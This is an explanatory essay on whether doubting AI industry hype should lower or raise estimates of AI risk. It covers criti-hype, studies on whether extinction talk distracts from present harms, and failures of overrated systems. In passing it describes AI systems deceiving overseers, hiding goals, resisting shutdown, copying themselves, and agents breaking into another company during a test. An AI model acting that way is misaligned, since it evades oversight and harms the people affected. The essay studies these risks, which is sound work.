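# Whether discounting AI hype should lower or raise estimates of AI risk

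## The question, and what hype, capability and risk mean in it

Companies that build artificial intelligence make big claims about it, and critics say much of this is hype. People at the same companies also warn that AI could one day kill a great many people, or everyone. Should someone who doubts the claims also doubt the warnings? Researchers, journalists and politicians disagree, and in September 2026 their debate reached a very wide audience.

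On Tuesday, September 8, a 27-year-old mathematician named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, first at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic. In posts on X quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence is a still theoretical AI that is smarter than the most capable humans.) He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

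The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He also wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Alignment is the problem of making sure an AI system does what people intend as it becomes more capable.

The caveats got less attention than the number. Hubinger was giving his own view, not a company estimate, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, and he rates the risk from the models available today as low. Coxon went further on CNN, saying that there is no risk of extinction right now and that the worst current models can do is hack into something and perhaps damage infrastructure, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear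 It Could Kill Us*. Both men fear a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

Coxon's resignation post passed 150 million views, according to a Bloomberg count cited in Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026). Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that concern among AI developers generally rises with seniority. A Pentagon official dismissed the episode as a doom loop. Many people saw the warnings as advertising. Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and most readers took Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* raises the suspicion that such forecasts are a roundabout way of assuring investors that the product is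 powerful. Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising.

Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he has nothing to gain from a higher valuation there. He still holds shares in OpenAI, however, so his finances do not settle the matter.

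Big Technology, a newsletter on the industry, complained that the public was hearing only two opinions: that AI has a good chance of killing us all, and that saying so is marketing. But even if the companies' claims about AI are inflated, the danger is not necessarily smaller. Discounting those claims could lower an estimate of AI risk, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on what exactly was inflated and which danger is being estimated. Legislators are already acting on their own answers to this question. Within days of the posts, Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, was convening a briefing for his colleagues, and Senator Ted Cruz, who usually advocates racing China, was calling for guardrails.

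### Hype, capability, reliability and reliance

Hype here means claims about a technology's performance or prospects that go beyond the evidence for them. In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), a paper on hype in the AI research community, Savannah Thais of Columbia University's Data Science Institute counts as hype any performance claim, story about capability or description of a system made without empirical or rigorous theoretical support. For empirical support, she requires that the result come from properly designed and reproducible research, that it hold outside the original experiment, and that the wording match what the researchers measured. By this standard, a company can report a high score on a multiple-choice test without hype, but not claim on the strength of that score that its model understands language.

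This definition depends on how well a claim is supported, so a claim can be hype and still turn out to be right. One of Thais's examples is self-driving cars. In 2015 Elon Musk called self-driving almost a solved problem, and in 2017 Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that the vision of self-driving cars was achievable right now. Driverless taxis later started carrying paying passengers in some American cities, but both claims were still hype because the evidence did not support them when they were made.

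Calling a claim hype removes a reason to believe it without giving a reason to believe the opposite. If a company announces that its new model can find flaws in any bank's software but publishes no test, a careful reader should go back to what she believed before the announcement, rather than conclude that the model can't do it.

The definition covers warnings as well as sales promises when they go beyond their evidence. The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's inflated claims and presents them as dangers. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) applies it to Coxon and Hubinger, while granting that both believe what they say.

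Companies most often exaggerate capability, which is what a system can do at its best on a task. Reliability is how consistently the system does the task correctly in real use. Reliance is how far people act on a system's output, or let the system act, without checking.

A program that looks for disease in chest scans shows the difference between capability, reliability and harm. Thais cites research in which a tool trained on medical images at one hospital may not work at another. Suppose the program is highly capable, in that it does very well on scans from the hospital that supplied its training data. In a second hospital, with other scanners and other patients, it misses more, so its reliability there is poor even though the program is unchanged. The harm depends on the role of the radiologists. If they read every scan themselves and use the program as a second opinion, the misses do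 little harm. If the hospital chose the program for its advertised score and bought it to employ fewer radiologists, the misses affect patients.

Capability also varies across tasks, so "AI is less able than they say" is a vaguer claim than it looks. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in early September that an AI system does not have to match every human ability to become very useful or very dangerous, only surpass enough of them. He is an interested party, but the point does not depend on trusting him. A model could be hopeless at running a shop and good at breaking into computers, and someone who had tried it only in the shop would have the wrong idea of what to worry about.

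### What a risk estimate is an estimate of

A usable estimate of risk names an event, a period and a probability. Hubinger's estimate has all three, putting the probability that all humans die within ten years above 10 percent. Other well-known estimates don't measure quite the same thing, though they circulate alongside his as if they did. Axios lists Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, at 10 to 20 percent for extinction, and Musk at as much as 20 percent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave 25 percent for things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction.

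These numbers are judgments, because there are no past cases to count. Big Technology calls them guesswork that looks mathematical only because it is given as a percentage. Axios is more charitable, saying that inside an AI lab, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. An estimate can depend heavily, slightly or not at all on company claims, and the number doesn't show which.

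The dangers fall into three groups. Loss-of-control risk is the risk that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and cannot be stopped. Coxon and Hubinger mainly discuss this risk, and people worry here about systems that deceive their overseers, copy themselves elsewhere or resist being shut down. Misuse risk is the risk that people use AI to do deliberate harm, for example to design a biological weapon or attack a power grid. It depends on uplift, the extra success that AI gives someone over what they could do without it. Malfunction risk is the risk of harm from systems that fail at the job they were given. Thais gives examples of institutions using such software to triage patients, allocate welfare benefits or pick employees for layoffs, often on performance claims that nobody had properly tested or that did not hold up in use.

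Discussions of extinction tend to leave out malfunction. Axios's account of what "doom" covers includes misuse and loss of control, but not failing welfare software. Some people who leave AI labs in protest, however, are more concerned with ordinary hazards. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned some weeks after Coxon. According to the blogger thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson is not especially worried about extinction but thinks the company is careless about more ordinary hazards.

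It isn't always obvious which family an event belongs to. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, programs that pursue a task through many steps on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their abilities. Their operators had not wanted this, which sounds like loss of control. But the agents were pursuing the goal of the test, and one could also say that OpenAI had built a bad test. Anthropic at first gave a similar explanation for break-ins by its own Claude models. In a letter to Congress it blamed misconfiguration and denied that the incidents were evidence of misaligned goals, and it later walked the letter back, according to a list of criticisms reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The label matters in practice because a company can fix a misconfigured test quickly.

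### What people mean by discounting hype

Someone who says "I discount the hype" may be making any of three corrections, and they often make more than one without noticing.

The most common correction to AI hype is that present systems do less than sellers claim. Suppose an office manager buys an AI assistant that is supposed to answer customers' emails, and ends up rewriting half the answers. She is right to lower her estimate of what the product can do. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes the average manager in similar terms, as someone who uses the models as a search engine and for drafting emails, finds them sometimes delightful and sometimes unimpressive, and does not understand the fuss. The office manager's experience is good evidence about the harm her assistant could do in her office. It is much weaker evidence against Hubinger's figure, because he and Coxon already agree that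 today's models are not about to end humanity. Her experience may also be slightly out of date, since the laboratories work with unreleased models for weeks before the public sees them.

A different correction is to expect future systems later than promised, or never. For example, a commuter in 2015 might hear that self-driving is nearly solved and buy an ordinary car anyway because she doesn't believe the forecast. This correction does affect an estimate of extinction risk, because the feared system does not exist yet. Paul Christiano, a veteran alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that same week, expects that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, they will lose control of it for good. Someone can accept that warning and still doubt that superintelligence is near. A fifteen-year delay would remove most of the danger from Hubinger's ten-year window, but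 unlike a system that never arrives, it would leave that danger for people alive afterwards.

The remaining correction is a source discount, which means trusting a speaker less because he gains from being believed. The office manager and the commuter instead apply capability discounts. Suppose a roofer knocks on a homeowner's door, says her roof will not last the winter, and offers to replace it. If she distrusts him, she has learned almost nothing about her roof and should go back to what she thought before he knocked. Her worry should shrink if it came only from him, but not if it came from a damp patch she had already noticed in the attic.

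A person can accept one of these corrections without accepting the others. Someone can find the current assistants mediocre and still expect rapid progress, and Axios describes much of the public in roughly this way, as underwhelmed by AI in daily use and frightened of where it is going. Someone else can distrust everything Anthropic publishes and still be impressed by its model after a week of use. Each correction bears on a different part of the case for worry, so each leads to a different conclusion about risk, and a person who says "it's all hype" could mean any of these corrections.

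People who draw a conclusion take three main positions. Some hold that warnings of catastrophe exaggerate what AI can do and are therefore part of the hype, so discounting the hype should lower the estimate of risk. Others hold that overrated systems do harm because people trust and deploy them, so signs of overrating should raise the estimate, at least for harms caused by failing systems. A third group holds that the warnings never depended on company claims, so discounting those claims should leave the estimate roughly unchanged.

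## The case that warnings of catastrophe are part of the hype

People who treat the warnings as hype got much of their vocabulary from Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech. In February 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT came out, he published a Medium essay called "You're Doing It Wrong". He argued that too many critics of technology accept the boosters' predictions of extraordinary change and simply call the change bad instead of good, without checking whether the product does what the company says.

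He named this habit criti-hype or, in the words that Jacobin quotes, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The critic starts from the company's claims, and his alarm makes the product look even more powerful.

Vinsel's examples of criti-hype include Shoshana Zuboff's work on what she calls surveillance capitalism and *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 film in which former technology employees describe how platforms manipulate their users. Both present social media companies as having great power to steer what people do, and the companies tell advertisers much the same thing. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw reports finding the term through the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps offering to investors. If Meta can't make people buy things at will, a critic who says it can is helping Meta promote itself.

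Vinsel also borrowed the historian David Brock's phrase "wishful worries" for worries about problems that it would be nice to have, since they could arise only if the technology worked. A man who is behind on his rent but worries that lottery winnings would spoil his children has a wishful worry.

### From the pause letter to 2026

The argument spread in earnest to warnings of AI catastrophe in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for an immediate pause on training more powerful AI systems. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the signatories. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* was one response. Vinsel discussed criti-hype on a Vice podcast episode, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. Later that year, the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about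 tomorrow's AI doomsday, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The 2024 paper *Big bang, low bar* quotes that line and disputes it.

Some of this argument was familiar to researchers before ChatGPT was released. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 interview study, experts said that stories about superintelligence were important but might draw attention away from pressing current issues.

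Vinsel had criticized outsiders who repeated a company's claims without checking them, but by 2026 the critics' targets, Coxon and Hubinger, were insiders. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), a piece for the British campaign Pull the Plug, accordingly redefines criti-hype as exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of the critic's own technology. Readers now have to ask what the speaker gains as well as whether he is right, because an insider may own shares, while an outsider who repeats a false claim may only be careless.

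The linguist Emily Bender, who wrote the 2025 book *The AI Con* with Alex Hanna, objects to how the news decides who counts as an expert on AI. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes her and says that people in the industry are believed uncritically, while reporters ignore their critics or label them sceptics. On this view, boosters and doomers have more in common than it seems, because both proclaim the technology's awesome power. Serazio jokes about the commercial appeal of such claims, saying that a machine that can wipe out civilization can surely deal with your work emails.

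### The argument in premises

People who call the warnings hype usually have three arguments in mind, and these support different conclusions. One is about powers that the machines lack:

1. An AI could wipe out humanity only if it had powers such as pursuing aims of its own and improving itself without human help.
2. No current system has those powers, and nobody has shown that one soon will.
3. So extinction by AI is unlikely, at least for the foreseeable future.

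Another is about who profits:

1. People who hear that a product could end the world also hear that it is extremely powerful.
2. AI companies gain when customers and investors believe this.
3. So the companies gain from the warnings, whether or not the people giving them mean to advertise.
4. A claim that profits the people making it is poor evidence unless something else supports it.
5. So the warnings alone should not change anyone's estimate much.

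The last is about attention, and about what the companies do with the fear:

1. The public's attention and legislators' time are limited.
2. Talk of future extinction uses up some of both and leaves less for the harms that AI does now.
3. It also gives the companies an excuse. If the technology is this dangerous, careful people had better build it first and write the rules themselves.
4. So people should talk less about extinction.

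Only the argument about missing powers gives anyone who accepts it a reason to lower their estimate of loss-of-control risk. The argument about profit is a reason to distrust the source, so it only cancels the warning's value as evidence. The argument about attention has no bearing on probability. A town council that neglects a burst water main because it spends every meeting on a possible earthquake would be right to change its agenda, but the earthquake would be just as likely.

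Most people who make these arguments also think that AI is doing a lot of harm. Prospect lists low-quality machine-made content, theft of intellectual property, energy-hungry data centres, poorly treated data workers and lost jobs, but worries most about the power that enthusiasm for AI gives to one industry. The publisher's description of Bender and Hanna's book lists real harm to jobs, health, society and the environment. Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves. So such a critic may put the probability of extinction near zero and still want AI regulated more strictly than Hubinger does.

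Some critics of AI think that calling it hype understates its harms. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, point to a job crisis and to people losing visas because of what AI tools flagged, and say that habitually deflating claims about AI is dangerously inadequate for understanding these harms.

### What the machines are supposed to lack

Richard Seymour makes the most developed version of the argument about missing powers, in Jacobin. He criticizes the standard story of how AI could escape control, which goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In that story, training leaves a system with a goal that nobody intended. Whatever the goal is, the system will achieve it more easily if it stays switched on, gathers resources and prevents people from changing the goal. So it has a reason to hide its goal until nobody can stop it.

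Seymour replies that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat does. It is a fixed mathematical function that runs each time somebody uses it. When researchers say that a model "wants" something, they are describing a regular pattern in its output in a way that helps them predict what it will do. In Seymour's view, people who warn of disaster mistake this description for a real cause inside the machine, one that can produce further goals such as self-preservation. Seymour argues that this mistake is what makes their warnings criti-hype.

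Seymour is right that the slip happens, but the danger may not depend on it. A thermostat with a broken sensor can overheat a house without having a goal. Safety depends on whether a system that meets an obstacle keeps finding other ways to the same result, and researchers can test for that without deciding what a goal is. Seymour accepts that describing systems as having goals predicts their behavior well across a range of tested conditions. If so, such descriptions might also predict that a system will resist being shut down. It is still uncertain whether these predictions would hold for a much more capable system in untested conditions, so the risk could be higher or lower than they suggest.

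Prospect attacks the idea of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. It says that in practice the industry's definition covers the human abilities that are commercially useful and perhaps technically achievable, and leaves out things like empathy. AI's real successes have come from models that do one thing very well, such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the structure of proteins. That may be a good reason to stop using the term AGI, but it is a weaker reason to worry less about AI, since an AI can be dangerous without being general. Prospect already credits AI with considerable powers, since it accepts that malicious users could use it to disrupt essential internet services and perhaps even to help build bioweapons, though it thinks this would be hard in practice.

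Another problem is that nobody can check the warnings. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses the term "deep hype" for promises of civilizational change set so far in an undefined future that nobody can verify them today. Ordinary hype fades once the product comes out and disappoints people, but deep hype can attract money and attention for decades.

This fits a good deal of talk about AGI. It fits Hubinger and Coxon less well, because Hubinger's estimate covers ten years and Coxon wrote of the end of this decade. Their predictions can be checked when those dates arrive, but that won't help anyone who has to decide now, and if the worst happened, nobody would be left to check. Independent tests, of which there are now quite a few, are the way to find out whether the powers are missing.

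### Banning a machine that reads emotions

The argument about missing powers is easier to judge in a case that doesn't involve catastrophe. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) discusses "Impossible AI", meaning systems sold for a task that no system could ever do. One of its main examples is software marketed as able to recognize emotions.

There is plenty of AI hype. In 2018 the European Union began using a system at its border that was supposed to detect lies from travellers' tiny facial movements. The Israeli company Faception claims it can tell from a photograph whether a person is a terrorist, and compares its method to a blood test. Much of the software that reads feelings from faces assumes that each emotion produces the same expression in everyone. Psychologists have repeatedly found that expressions of the same emotion vary both within and between cultures. If they are right, more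 data and bigger models will not help, because the face doesn't contain the information.

Suppose a campaigner wants to ban emotion recognition software in offices. If she argues that it reveals workers' feelings and that no employer should have such power, she also tells employers that the product works. The seller can then answer her objection with a consent form, and the police can ask for an exemption because a machine that detects lies would help them. If she argues instead that the software cannot tell what anyone is feeling, a consent form does not answer her objection, and the police have no better reason to use the software than employers do.

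The European Union's AI Act shows how much can depend on this. The first draft, in 2021, mainly required that users be told about emotion recognition and added some privacy protection. Campaigners objected that this risked legitimizing a practice with almost no scientific basis. The final law bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools but makes an exception for investigating crimes. Sharma attributes the law's weakening to political compromise, so it would be unfair to blame how the campaigners argued. Still, the exception makes sense only to someone who thinks the software works.

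Sharma sees a milder version of the same mistake in the United States, where officials mostly discuss the technology in terms of fairness and bias. A program would pass a fairness test if it misread everyone's face equally often.

Vinsel's advice is good here, because a campaigner who checks the claim first ends up with a better argument and perhaps a better law. But the case for calling emotion recognition impossible rests on decades of research about faces, and the critics of extinction warnings have no comparable evidence that an AI could never improve itself or evade its operators. They can say that nobody has demonstrated these abilities, which is a weaker claim and could become false. Emotion recognition can also do harm even if it doesn't work, since a traveller whom the machine wrongly marks as a liar still has to explain herself to the border guard.

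### Whether fear sells anything

The argument about profit assumes that frightening people is good for business, which isn't obvious. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, imagines a door-to-door salesman selling a microwave that cooks perfectly but leaves its owner unable to ever work again and has a 2 to 25 percent chance of destroying the human race. Smith would turn the salesman away and call the FBI.

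The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* argues that warnings of catastrophe can serve as marketing. It cites research going back to the 1940s, which found that an argument is more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical people, when the speaker admits its weaknesses. Its example is OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back its GPT-2 model as too dangerous. OpenAI eventually released the model, and the main result was that more people wondered what the company was building.

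These views can both be right if the audiences are different. A household choosing a microwave wants different things from a fund choosing investments, and the fund might like to hear that a technology could change everything. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and reports themes of efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs, so companies advertising to ordinary customers seem to promise help with running a business. If warnings of catastrophe help sell AI, they probably do so by reaching investors through the news. This doesn't show what the companies intend, and even the worst intentions would justify only the source discount.

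### Testing whether extinction talk distracts the public

Critics of extinction warnings have said for years that the warnings draw attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

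The researchers assigned each person to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence, another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content. Afterwards, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened.

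The frightening headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms also rose slightly, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though they should have fallen if the critics were right. The second increase could easily be chance once the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

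One result did suggest that extinction warnings distract from immediate harms. In the May experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi asked again in June with more people and found a difference of 0.11 points the other way, which is indistinguishable from zero. The June experiment wasn't an exact repeat, because each person rated every statement instead of one picked at random. But it was larger, and it probably would have detected a real effect the size of the one in May.

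The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about biased software or lost jobs, at least straight afterwards. They provide little evidence about the effect of months of headlines. The distraction argument is also about limited resources, such as front-page space and legislators' time, and worry may not be one of them, since someone can give every concern ten out of ten on a questionnaire.

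In May the researchers also asked people how powerful they thought AI was. The answers would help show whether the scare makes the product seem more impressive, but the article does not report them.

### Whether it distracts policymakers

A critic can accept all of this and reply that the main concern was always regulators rather than the public. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, writes in Prospect that people who build regulation around a future fantasy "lose sight of where the real power lies".

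The fullest case for this is *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), from AlgorithmWatch, a European organization that monitors automated decision-making. It begins with the tobacco companies, which responded to evidence that smoking kills by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies found a better method, flooding the debate with risks that haven't happened yet. Official documents on AI risk, such as an American one from 2016 and a European one from 2021, didn't mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated an extinction warning from an open letter published that May. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States, and some months after that she was pushing to water down much of the AI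 Act.

This sequence of events is suggestive, but it does not prove cause, because other things happened in the same years, including the release of ChatGPT. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the May letter, but so had many academics, politicians, and people from civil society, so von der Leyen was not repeating an opinion held only by companies. While the extinction warnings were most prominent, the AI Act gained bans on emotion recognition at work and school that were missing from the 2021 draft.

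In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the distraction argument into four supposed effects of extinction talk: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, companies steering debate towards the future, and politicians legislating for future AI. For each, they ask whether the effect exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it takes anything away from efforts to address present harms.

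There is little evidence for most of the argument that warnings of catastrophe are part of the hype. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the simplest explanation is the release of ChatGPT, which would account for both the investment and the fear. Executives have dominated policy debates in many industries, and in tobacco and energy they usually played risks down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models and signed several about deepfakes and other current problems. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses.

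The authors concede that extinction talk could cause some distraction. Someone worried about bias will want developers to clean up their training data, for instance, while someone worried about runaway systems may think this wouldn't reduce the risk. One author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The same reason for discounting warnings from interested parties applies to this paper, although the veto can be checked independently.

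Both sides rely on examples. Counting hearings, bills and regulators' staff by subject before and after March 2023 would give better evidence than another speech by von der Leyen. The record on emotion recognition in Washington is a small sample of what such a count might show. After a hearing in January 2020, Sharma found only one more substantive discussion of the technology in Congress, and Biden's long executive order did not mention it. So legislators were neglecting at least this present harm three years before the pause letter, for reasons unrelated to fears of extinction.

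### Fear as a reason to build

One part of the distraction argument has better support, though it concerns the companies more than the public. According to Jacobin, fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015. The founders wanted a competitor to DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, which Google had recently bought. Musk, an early backer, was saying that AI might kill everyone but climate change would not. Dario Amodei voiced similar fears, worked at OpenAI and left to found Anthropic. People ask why anyone would build something they think has a 10 percent chance of killing everybody. Seymour's answer is that "the risk is the justification": if conscientious people don't build it, worse people will.

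Smith independently gives the same reason and adds one he thinks people rarely mention, the hope that a sufficiently powerful AI would let its makers live forever. Belsunces Gonçalves finds the pattern among venture capitalists as well. Investors who say they are protecting humanity's future can present an extreme gamble as a moral duty.

This history counts somewhat against the idea that the warnings are advertising. In 2015, years before OpenAI had a product to promote, its founders were already saying they were afraid. Still, a sincere belief can also be very convenient for the people who hold it.

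The founders' argument that "somebody worse will build it" may also have been self-defeating. It is a good reason to build only if somebody worse really would, about as soon. Each new laboratory founded on this reasoning gives the others one more rival, and in September Coxon complained that the two laboratories he had worked for were racing. If powerful AI is as dangerous as the founders feared, then by acting on that fear they have probably brought the danger closer. Someone who accepts this part of the critics' case has a reason to raise her estimate of the risk, unless she also believes that AI lacks the powers claimed for it.

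## The case that overrated systems are dangerous because they are overrated

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for years that language models can do less than their makers claim. He also thinks they could get many people killed. He explained how he could believe both in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, written in late March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4.

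He did not expect machines to start improving themselves any time soon, and he called language models an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI. In the near term he worried about mediocre AI, meaning software that is unreliable but widely deployed. By deployment he meant both how many people use the software and how much of the world it can reach. A startup called Adept had just raised $350 million to connect language models to almost any program on a computer, although the models regularly produced false information.

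Marcus wrote that "the critical variable is not intelligence but power", and that power often comes down to access. One idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. If that is right, someone who lowers her estimate of how intelligent AI systems are has not learned much about the danger until she also asks what people are letting the systems do.

Marcus's essay mixes misuse and malfunction, two dangers that depend on reliability in different ways. Most of his deadliest scenarios involve misuse by criminals or terrorists, who might use AI propaganda to start a war or use AI to help spread a pathogen worse than Covid. A fraudster can tolerate a mediocre tool, because if he sends a million emails and 999,000 fool nobody, he still has a thousand victims. But a hospital that uses the same tool is harmed by each mistake. Being overrated matters mainly for malfunction, because it leads honest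 people to trust a system that they would otherwise have checked.

### Whether Marcus has changed his mind

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon told Anderson Cooper on CNN that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied that nobody needs to worry about that scenario. He doesn't believe machines are trying to take over, and he says they are not yet superintelligent, though he presumes they eventually will be. He has also never seen a convincing explanation of how superintelligent machines that were trying to take over would kill every human. He thinks Coxon is a good witness to what people inside the laboratories believe.

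Marcus was not predicting extinction in 2023 either, though he helped to publicize Geoffrey Hinton's fears that year. He signed the pause letter in March but not the one-sentence statement two months later about "the risk of extinction", according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). In an interview in Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, he said people might use AI to manipulate markets and cause mayhem, Russia might be wrongly blamed, and the dispute could escalate into nuclear war. He added, "Extinction? I don't know." A person can consistently think that AI may kill thousands of people but will not kill everyone by 2030. In October 2026 Marcus warned that AI will cost lives and that letting companies police themselves is not enough, according to Moriarty's *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*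 (2026).

His tone has changed more than his forecast. In 2023 his answer to whether AI would kill us all was "I don't know, and you don't either". He also wrote that criticizing people for worrying about the wrong risks wasn't helping anybody. In 2026 he calls the extinction scenarios absurd fantasies and says the constant focus on them has made things worse. He lists the pause letter among the publicity successes of the "doomers" without mentioning there that he signed it.

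Marcus's old argument also weakens one of his new ones. If access matters more than intelligence, the absence of superintelligence is not very reassuring, since the idiot with the nuclear codes was dangerous without it. His point that it would be hard to kill every last person is stronger, because it is true whether or not the machines are clever.

Marcus's tone seems to have changed because of what he thinks the warnings did. His essay *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* argues that people who warned of imminent AGI gave the companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that language models were vital to the nation. According to the essay, Dario Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or for drones that attack without a human in the loop, uses for which the models were not reliable enough. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon,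 then turned to OpenAI, which signed a looser contract. Marcus fears that armies using unreliable software could accidentally escalate a war and cause thousands or even millions of unnecessary deaths.

This is the largest harm anyone attributes to overrating AI, but there is little evidence that overrating caused it. Marcus himself says only that Hegseth was aggressive "perhaps in part" because of the hype. Armies also buy weapons because they fear that their rivals will get them first. In this case, the person selling the product was also the one insisting that it was not good enough.

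Marcus supports his low opinion of the models with a list he drafted in the summer of 2025, which includes failures at telling the time, counting letters and following the rules of chess. Lists like this go out of date quickly. But his warning about war would still hold if the models stopped making every mistake on the list, as long as they remained less reliable than the people deploying them thought.

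### Four ways for a system not to work

Marcus argues from a few striking examples. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) collected cases more systematically in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. They use "functionality" to mean, roughly, whether a product does what it is meant to do. They started from a database of more than 800 AI controversies that journalists had helped to compile, and kept the 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed and someone had reported harm. They sorted these failures into four groups.

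Some systems are built for impossible tasks. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that could supposedly predict whether someone was a criminal from a photograph of their face, "with no racial bias". Critics replied that the only plausible link between a face and a criminal record is bias in who gets labelled a criminal. Raji and colleagues also count predictive policing among these impossible tasks, because accurate data on when and where crimes happen does not exist and never will.

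Other systems attempt a feasible task but are badly engineered. In 2014 the BBC found that some foreign students in Britain were paying other people to sit their English exams. The testing company, ETS, used voice recognition to look for cheats and classified 97 percent of 58,459 tests as suspicious (58 percent as invalid and 39 percent as questionable). The Home Office started cancelling visas, although it had nobody who could judge the method. Experts later gave estimates of the error rate ranging from 1 to 30 percent. About 12,500 people appealed and 3,600 won, but few won by proving that they hadn't cheated.

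A system can also pass its tests and then fail in public use. When someone asked Google what to do during a seizure, the search engine's language model missed a negation and returned advice from a list of things *not* to do.

The last group is failures of communication, in which the seller misdescribes the product. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, at the default confidence threshold. The service wrongly matched 28 of them with police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should set the threshold at 95 or 99 percent. But it had promoted the service with thresholds of 80 or 85 percent and put the advice to raise them in manuals that users didn't read. At least one police force said it hadn't known it needed to change the setting.

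Only this last group involves hype in the strict sense. A hospital could buy a badly engineered program from an honest seller who had not tested it enough. But the groups overlap, since a seller of software for an impossible task is bound to overstate what it does. The collection also can't be used to estimate how often AI fails. Raji and colleagues chose cases because something had gone wrong, so they have no count of the systems that worked, and a list of failures is not enough to support their warning that the market is "saturated" with dysfunctional products.

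"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" aims its main complaint at critics of AI, drawing on Vinsel's idea of criti-hype. It argues that people who debate AI's fairness or misuse usually assume that the product works. It treats fear of losing control of AI as an extreme example, because anyone who worries that a machine will pursue the wrong objective too well must believe that companies can get machines to pursue any clearly stated objective.

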